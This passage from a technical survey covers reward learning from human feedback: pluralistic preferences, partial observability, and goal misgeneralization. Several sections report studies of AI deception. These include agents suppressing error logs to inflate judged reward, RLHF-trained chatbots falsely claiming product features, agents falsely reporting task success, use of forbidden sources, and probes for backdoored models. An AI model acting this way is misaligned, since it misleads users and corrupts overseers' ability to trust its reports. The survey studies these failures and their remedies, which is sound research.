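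The models were given the goal, so this experiment tests overlap, not hidden context. The fully tied data contain no example of a person concerned with harmlessness judging an ordinary request, so a model cannot learn from them what that person would prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real systems seldom observe users' goals and leave that case open.

Hiding the goal from the reward model would change the effect of randomising prompts. In the fully tied data, a model could often guess the goal from the prompt, so hiding it might barely reduce accuracy on similar data. With random prompts, the prompt no longer indicates the goal, and the model has to fit one score to a mixture of goals. Predicting what a particular user wants would then require recording or inferring the goal.

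### Inferring the user from past choices

A user's tastes often stay much the same from one comparison to the next, so earlier choices can reveal them. Variational preference learning, a method from 2024, uses this. As Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, an encoder reads several of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a vector z, which stands for that user's tastes. The reward model then scores each answer using the prompt, the answer and z. Training maximises

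E[log P(verdict | z)] − β × KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving its distribution, q, away from a standard distribution, p, that is the same for every user. The penalty prevents overfitting to a few comparisons, but the encoder can avoid it completely by ignoring the user.

Kim and Kim found that, on a dataset with two or four types of user and varied prompts, the encoder placed all users in one cluster, so the types could not be told apart. The reward model did not use z and again learned a single reward for everyone. Kim and Kim attribute this to noisy feedback and to a reward model that can predict most choices well enough from the text alone.

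They detect collapse by reversing every choice in a user's history, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder gave the imaginary user an average z that was roughly the negative of the original user's, while a collapsed encoder gave both users the same average. On a simple dataset about pets, an encoder built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model passed this test and one built on an 8-billion-parameter model failed it, so using a larger model did not prevent collapse. To address the problem, they add a training penalty that applies unless the two averages point in opposite directions, and they change how the model represents and uses z. They report less collapse and better predictions of preferences.

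*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a way to adapt a reward model to a new person without retraining. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives a few of the person's comparisons as input and predicts their next choice. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can keep making errors even with unlimited comparisons. This happens because it estimates the person's reward weights by applying a fixed linear map to an average of their choices, but the true relation between that average and the weights is not linear.

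The paper presents this as a limit of binary labels in general, but its proof does not support such a broad claim. The paper assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with fixed weights on known features. Ordinary logistic regression would recover one person's weights from unlimited comparisons by that person, provided that the features vary enough. The impossibility results for anonymous data do not apply, because the comparisons are known to come from the same person.

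Sun and colleagues add the time each person takes to answer. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response time gives information about the strength of a preference that a single choice doesn't. In their analysis, adding it removes the lasting error, and it also improved results in experiments on synthetic and human decision data. Response time should be most useful when there are few comparisons, since two users may make the same five choices but differ greatly in how strongly they prefer them.

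### Linking labels and asking people directly

Personalisation is impossible when a system knows nothing about the people it serves, and it may be undesirable when a developer wants the same safety standards for everyone. Shirali and colleagues therefore study what is needed to train one policy on the average reward. Pairs of labels known to come from the same person are enough for a partial correction. Developers can use these pairs to estimate how much preferences vary between people, then use this variance to adjust the predicted chance that a random person prefers A to B.

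An exact method is possible if someone from every user type judges each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person prefers A to B are exp(Δ), where Δ is A's lead in that person's reward. For several people judging independently, the odds that all choose A, as against all choosing B, are

exp(Δ₁) × exp(Δ₂) × … × exp(Δₙ) = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

Unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the sum of the leads, and dividing by the number of people gives the average. But this method discards every pair on which people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three user types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and yields the right answer must also discard those pairs. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores would use all the data, but it would require training and storing more models.

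The researchers tested the unanimity method on chatbot data relabelled for three types of simulated user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. A standard reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while a model trained on unanimous choices agreed on 93.9%. The researchers got those unanimous choices by sampling from the simulated users until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

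Developers can also ask for the missing variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting reasons along with choices, or using background information such as a user's history. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a method that guides users in reflecting on their values and turning vague ones into concrete preferences. This could reveal differences that a short history of choices would miss, but it depends on people being able to describe what they want.

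These methods recover facts about the person giving the label. They would not have helped with the feeding robot, because the position of the food changes during every run and doesn't depend on who is judging. A judge could explain that one run was worse because the food fell, but the reward model still could not detect whether food had spilled in the next run.

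## What does RLHF reward when the human judge cannot see everything?

In the Feeding task with the food hidden, the labels reflected spilled food but the reward model's inputs did not. Suppose instead that the reward model receives every sensor reading, while the person comparing the runs watches through a camera that does not show the floor. That person will judge a run that spills food out of view the same as a clean one. A reward model that fits these judgments perfectly will reward whatever looks good on camera.

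People often cannot see everything a language model does when it acts as an agent. It runs commands, reads web pages and edits files, while the user may see only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyze what RLHF rewards in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

### The return as it appears to the judge

Lang and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of states s. Its true return, G(s), is the total reward along the way. The policy sees the states, but the judge sees only a sequence of observations o, such as the lines of a log, and different runs can leave the same log. After reading it, the judge gives each run a probability B(s | o) of having produced that log. These probabilities form the belief matrix B, with a row for each log and a column for each run. The judge values a log at the average return of the runs that might lie behind it:

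(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

The judge then chooses between logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. Standard RLHF treats the choices as verdicts on the runs themselves. If each run s always leaves the same log O(s), unlimited comparisons teach the reward model the apparent return, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Training therefore maximises J_obs, the policy's average apparent return, when the goal was to maximise J, its average true return.

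J_obs and J differ because the judge does not know what the policy has learned to do. Lang and colleagues show that the two would be equal for a judge who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because such a judge could work out the policy's average return without looking at any log.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a run, E⁺, is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. A policy's errors are the averages over the runs it produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy, usually the one with the best true return:

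- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

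Now take a policy π_obs that is best by apparent return but not by true return, and a policy π* that is best by true return but not by apparent return. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, π_obs must show at least one of the two failures relative to π*. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

π_obs has a higher apparent return J_obs than π* but a lower true return J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

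### A silent log

In one example, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can then try to install a second package. It earns another 10 points if the second installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes this, so the agent loses 1 more point for a hidden failure than for a visible one.

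If the log shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried the second package, failed and hidden the failure. The judge's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. The table works out the returns for two combinations of suspicion and the package's chance of installing:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
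|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to suppress errors because the judge half believes that an empty log means the agent stopped. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. In the second case, the agent should stop because the package will probably fail. But a very suspicious judge takes the resulting log as a sign that the agent hid a failure, so the agent learns to make the attempt anyway, where the judge can see it. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

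If a hidden failure is r points worse than a visible one, suppressing errors looks better than showing them whenever the judge's suspicion that silence hides a failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the judge has to be more than 83% sure before showing errors looks better. When the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because suppressing errors always looks better than stopping. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success leaves a better one.

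In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a package that leaves no message when it installs correctly. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation worked, but the user finds the extra text annoying. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the annoyance subtracts 1 point. If the judge thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, the agent learns to stop after Python and still get credit for NumPy. Below 30%, it learns to use detailed logging. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but the judge never rates it highest, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it succeeds and an error message when it fails.

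The agent that stops and takes the credit shows deceptive inflation and also meets the formal definition of overjustification. Quiet installation sometimes earns less credit than it deserves, and stopping avoids that risk but lowers true return. The definition therefore covers an agent that justifies nothing, as well as the student's over-long report.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Engineers who knew the judge's beliefs could correct for them by looking for a return G whose averages (B·G)(o) explain the choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this may still not identify the true return, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the judge. Another return G̃ predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

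G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for every log. For example, suppose the judge thinks two runs are equally likely to have produced the same log. Adding 10 to the return of one and subtracting 10 from the other leaves the log's value unchanged, so no comparison can reveal the difference. The matrix Γ sums the rewards of individual states into returns for whole runs, and its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that can arise this way. This rules out some changes in ker B, because a state's reward must be the same in every run that includes it. If the judge sees everything, ker B contains only zero and the ambiguity disappears.

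Lang and colleagues tested the correction on the two installation examples, with a simulated judge whose exact choice probabilities they gave to the learner:

| Second package | Chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learns to | With the judge's beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the driver | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install, errors visible |
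| Needs the driver | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, errors visible | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Use detailed logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The correction fails in the first row because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The judge's choices reveal only the average reward of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. A learned reward can therefore be far too high for success with errors suppressed and still fit every choice. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

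The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Stopping and a quiet success produce the same log, but every state in a run that stops also appears in runs that the judge can identify. Those runs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average for the shared log.

Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return when there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, a return that fits all the feedback can lead to a policy even worse than the one from standard RLHF. The method also needs the probability that a judge gives to every possible run, and nobody holds such detailed beliefs about a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to the reward.

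*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler approach for cases where an AI would understand the judge's observations no better than the judge does. Engineers would train the reward model only on the part of the record the judge saw. The model would then interpret the same evidence the judge did, and could in theory apply what it learned to fuller records later.

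### Attributes that the objective leaves out

If a judge cannot see something or infer it from the log, the learned reward may leave it out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what optimisation does to omitted attributes. In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only some of these. The designer wants more of all four, and limited attention and screen space force trade-offs between them.

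Their first theorem states that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. In the example, the total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality would end with about 7.1 of each and zero of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

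The floor at zero limits that loss. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit, so that the total eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set for every u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

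The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more to produce than the last. It fails if giving up a unit of well-being always yields a unit of revenue that the designer values equally, because the trade then never makes things worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can avoid the loss by keeping the omitted attributes fixed, or by regularly rewriting the objective to include whatever currently matters most, provided in the second case that the system changes the world slowly and wastes no resources. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. But their model assumes that the designer sees the full state of the world before each rewrite. A designer who cannot see community well-being falling has no reason to add it to the objective.

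### Did RLHF teach models to mislead evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people as well as models. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often the evaluators were wrong before and after RLHF:

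| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the share of correct outputs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. These programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

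However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in the code for the story task. The reward model never received the story, so it could not recognise the right answer. The policy received only a short opening passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

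Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In their account, Wen's group defended the reward model's limited view as part of a realistic evaluation. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentions this limit and that they would count it as a bug in any real training pipeline. When they removed the story but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose, so the missing story does not fully explain the original result.

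The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, though the evaluators did accept more wrong answers. The critique covers only the general reward model in the story task, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model. The story experiment also differs from the theory of Lang and colleagues because the evaluators had the story but little time to search it, whereas the reward model had no access to it.

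### False claims about products and completed tasks

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shopping task in which the judge lacks information that the chatbot has. The chatbot sees a table of features for three products. The customer sees at most the prices and asks for something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customer and rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, before finding out whether the product was suitable. As RLHF continued, these ratings rose while the customers' benefit fell below zero, the benefit of buying nothing.

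In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured what such a chatbot claimed about the cheapest product. The figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| What the chatbot's data showed about the requested feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This closely fits deceptive inflation, because the customer could not check the feature before rating the conversation. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had mainly weakened the link between these beliefs and the model's claims, and had damaged the beliefs less.

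Agents also report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found an overall false-success rate of 75.8% on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by operating simulated apps. On a telecom benchmark, where the simulated user could independently check the system's state, agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failures. Independent checking may explain the lower rate, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis because it has only one such setting. The study examined finished models, so it cannot show whether RLHF caused the false claims.

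### Feedback after the outcome is known

The shopping chatbot benefits from false claims because the customer rates it on what they expect to happen. In *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, Liang and colleagues delay the rating:

1. The chatbot gives advice, and a simulated customer decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as finding out that the television does not have 8K resolution.
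3. The evaluator rates the conversation in the light of that outcome.

Persuasive advice can still influence what the customer buys, but it no longer influences the evaluator's judgment of how the purchase turned out. The simulation may contain mistakes, but training does not reward the chatbot for trying to cause them, because its words do not affect the simulated facts.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation once before learning the outcome and once afterwards:

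| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit (−1 to 1) | Share of buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

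Shopping suits this method because the outcome is simple and arrives quickly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations. The feedback can also miss harms that the chosen outcome doesn't reveal. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so this feedback would not expose a chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase. And if a harm takes years to appear, someone has to know enough about it to include it in the simulation.

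### Critics that read the whole record

Another option is to have an AI read what the judge has no time to read. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a critic alongside the agent. The critic sees the full record of the agent's actions and writes an accusation that quotes its evidence. A separate model checks that the quotations are genuine and support the accusation. If they do, the agent loses reward. Honest behaviour is the agent's best choice as long as the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by exploiting the evaluator's limited view.

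In one test, Li and colleagues gave agents a search task and a forbidden source that contained the answers. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained only on getting the right answer used the forbidden source 99.9% of the time. Adding a fixed critic, which received no training of its own, reduced this only to 97.3%. With a critic that kept learning as the agent changed, the figure fell to zero, and the agent legitimately answered 46.8% of questions correctly, up from 27.6% before any training. A fixed critic did better with an 8-billion-parameter agent, but that agent still used the forbidden source 24.8% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed critic misses some forms of deception, which training then reinforces.

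The checks on the critic matter too. Without the test for genuine quotations, the verifier approved about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden source almost every time. These are small models, and the forbidden act was plainly visible in the record, whereas a critic cannot report a consequence that the record does not contain.

Lang and colleagues mention a compromise that takes fewer resources, combining many judgements based on a partial view with a few based on the full record, which take more resources to collect. The full-record judgements could supply the comparisons that the ambiguity theorem shows are missing, if they cover the runs that look alike in the partial view.

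### Asking the model what it knows

The policy often has information that the judge lacks, so the judge could try to get it from the policy, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. A judge who could get reliable answers to questions such as whether an installation had failed would be close to seeing everything. But when RLHF rewards answers that look good, it also rewards reassuring answers to those questions. Training a model to admit failure is not straightforward either. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tested one such method, failure-conditional anchoring, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found no detectable change in the average rate of false success claims.

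The alternative is to read the answer from the model's internal state. The shopping results are somewhat encouraging, because the chatbot's multiple-choice probabilities stayed closer to the facts than its sales talk did. Wen and colleagues had less success with a probe, a small classifier meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with ordinary RLHF.

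The probe may have missed information in the models that their outputs were wrong, or the models may not have contained that information. In the second case, no elicitation method could have helped. Even a model that does contain the information may represent it in terms that do not match human concepts, and Lang and colleagues point out that someone would then have to translate it before a judge could use it.

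## Why can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

When human judges miss something, the reward based on their verdicts is wrong. A video game avoids this problem because a program can check whether the player picked up a coin. But an agent can receive a correct reward throughout training and still learn to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with a misgeneralized goal keeps its skills in new circumstances but earns little reward, because it acts as if it had a different goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

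In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would get it to do so. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knows the order often leads the way. When researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it and steadily lost points, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent had the information to notice the mistake, because its inputs included its past rewards.

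### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

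An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so its score should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

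Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent went for coins wherever they were. The original levels already differed in layout and enemies, but this did not help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

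Separating cases don't always work so quickly. In a maze game that rewarded agents for reaching a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area in training.

"Go right" only roughly describes what the CoinRun agents learned, because the two parts of each agent learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

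### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer always asked for both values before giving the answer.

The model generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt said to give the value once all the variables were known. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer" equally well.

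Another of their cases, InstructGPT, is harder to classify. This early model, trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training included few harmful requests, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred informative answers even to harmful requests. If they did, the reward was wrong, and this was not goal misgeneralization.

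### Is the error in the policy or the reward?

In its pure form, goal misgeneralization is a spurious-correlation error in the policy. The coin is on the screen and the reward is correct, but the training data contain no levels where getting the coin and going right require different actions.

The simulated arm that learned to spin instead of reaching its target also relied on a misleading correlation, but the mistake was in its learned reward. Chen and colleagues call this reward confusion. One can distinguish the two failures by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The spinning arm scored highly, while a CoinRun agent that misses the coin scores zero. Training on the new situations with the same reward would therefore tend to correct the CoinRun agent but reinforce the spinning.

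An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training data includes cases that distinguish that goal from the right one, if those cases have too little effect on training. In another game, Shah and colleagues' agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. In training, it had sometimes earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield, but favoring shields too much had lowered its score only slightly. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

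Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the substitute goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Returns range from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε the shortfall at which training stops improving the policy. All other levels reward the two goals equally well. If α ≤ ε, they prove, some policy pursues the substitute goal perfectly and has

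average shortfall in training ≤ α ≤ ε

average shortfall in use > βC

With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in use.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the true goal or that they can achieve more often. In one of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

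### When the agent cannot see the coin

If the agent cannot see the coin during training or use, it can learn only where randomly placed coins tend to be. It may run past a coin just as the original agent did, but the cause is missing information, and training on more levels will not fix that. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is not goal misgeneralization, because the agent cannot reliably pursue the coin.

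An agent's internal state can also lack information about a coin that is on the screen. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two controllers to decide, at each step of CoinRun, whether an expert should take over from an agent that ignored the coin. The controller that received the game image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation of the image called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges.

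Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since calling for help near ledges worked well and may just have been easier to learn. If they are right, a spurious correlation in training can also cause a missing-information problem for any monitor that relies on the agent's internal state.

### A hidden cause behind the observations

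A hidden variable can also mislead an agent that sees everything it needs to act well. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Human activity makes traffic heavy by day and sparse at night, but the car's sensors record only the brightness and the traffic, not the activity. A policy trained on this data may treat darkness as a sign of an empty road, then fail when a special event fills the streets at night.

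Human activity is a confounder in the strict sense. In their model, a hidden variable cₜ influences each part i of the next state, but not the reward:

sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱ(· | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ) and reward = r(sₜ, aₜ)

The car doesn't need data on why the road is busy, because its sensors detect the traffic. The hidden reason for the traffic therefore causes a spurious-correlation error. A horn that the sensors cannot detect would cause a missing-information error, because the horn itself affects which action is right.

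The aim is a policy that does as well as possible under the worst distribution of c within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Earlier robust methods let the next state vary without regard to causes such as c. Allowing only small changes leaves out the busy night, while allowing large ones includes many situations that could never occur and makes the policy too cautious. Ding and colleagues construct T-step tasks, with a reward of at most 1 per step, in which the older approach does at least T/8 worse under large shifts in c, however much variation it allows.

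Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, cannot observe c, so it approximates the effect of changing it:

1. Choose a share of the recorded states and, in each, pick one variable at random, such as brightness.
2. Replace its value with one from another recorded state that differs greatly in that variable but little in the rest. A busy day becomes a busy night.
3. Predict the next state and the reward with a learned model, which also learns which variables affect which and pays a penalty for unnecessary links.
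4. Train the policy on a mixture of real and modified data.

They tested it on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks whose correlations changed after training. A score of 1 is what the standard algorithm, SAC, earned before the change:

| Task | SAC | Best of six earlier methods | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Car type | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Behaviour | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
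| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Without the change, RSC-SAC scored at least 0.92 on every task, so its robustness reduced performance only slightly. A simpler method, penalising large weights in the policy's first layer, helped when one of the correlated variables was irrelevant to the task, but not when both were relevant.

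The algorithm effectively generates the missing rows. Some of them will be wrong, because a swap can break a real causal link as well as a spurious one. Performance fell sharply when more than 80% of the data was modified. The rewards for the generated rows are also predictions, so they would be unreliable if the hidden variable affected the reward. Ding and colleagues tested only states described by a modest number of variables, not camera images.

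### Choosing levels by regret

Adding varied levels is the simplest remedy, but someone has to guess which variations matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary find them. The regret of a policy on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those:

minimise over policies π: max over level distributions Λ of regret(π; Λ)

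If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary chooses those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return under any mixture of the available levels, however rare the levels that separate the cheese from the corner were in the original set. The approach resembles group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, but using regret instead of raw scores keeps the adversary from choosing impossible levels. An adversary looking for low scores would choose a maze with unreachable cheese, where every agent scores zero. The regret there is also zero, because no agent could do better.

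In three maze games, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until levels that distinguished it from the right goal made up about 10% of the training set in two games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. With this approach, the most advanced adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible return on each, prevented the failure at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

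An adversary normally has to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest score the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance on distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only when the edits could create some. The method also needs the reward to be correct on these unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something.

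Missing information weakens the method further. Suppose some levels hide a prize behind one of two identical doors. Whatever the agent does, its regret on one of the two versions is at least 0.5. In other levels, the agent can see the coin but ignores it, and gets it by accident 60% of the time, for a regret of 0.4. The adversary will always choose the door levels, even though the agent can improve only on the coin levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. When the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

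### Asking for help

Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent keep many policies that fit the training data and defer to a person when those policies disagree. In CoinRun, a coin-seeking policy and a right-running policy would disagree as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent that acts only when all its policies agree may ask for help too often, while the behavior of an agent that averages its policies depends on how much weight each one starts with.

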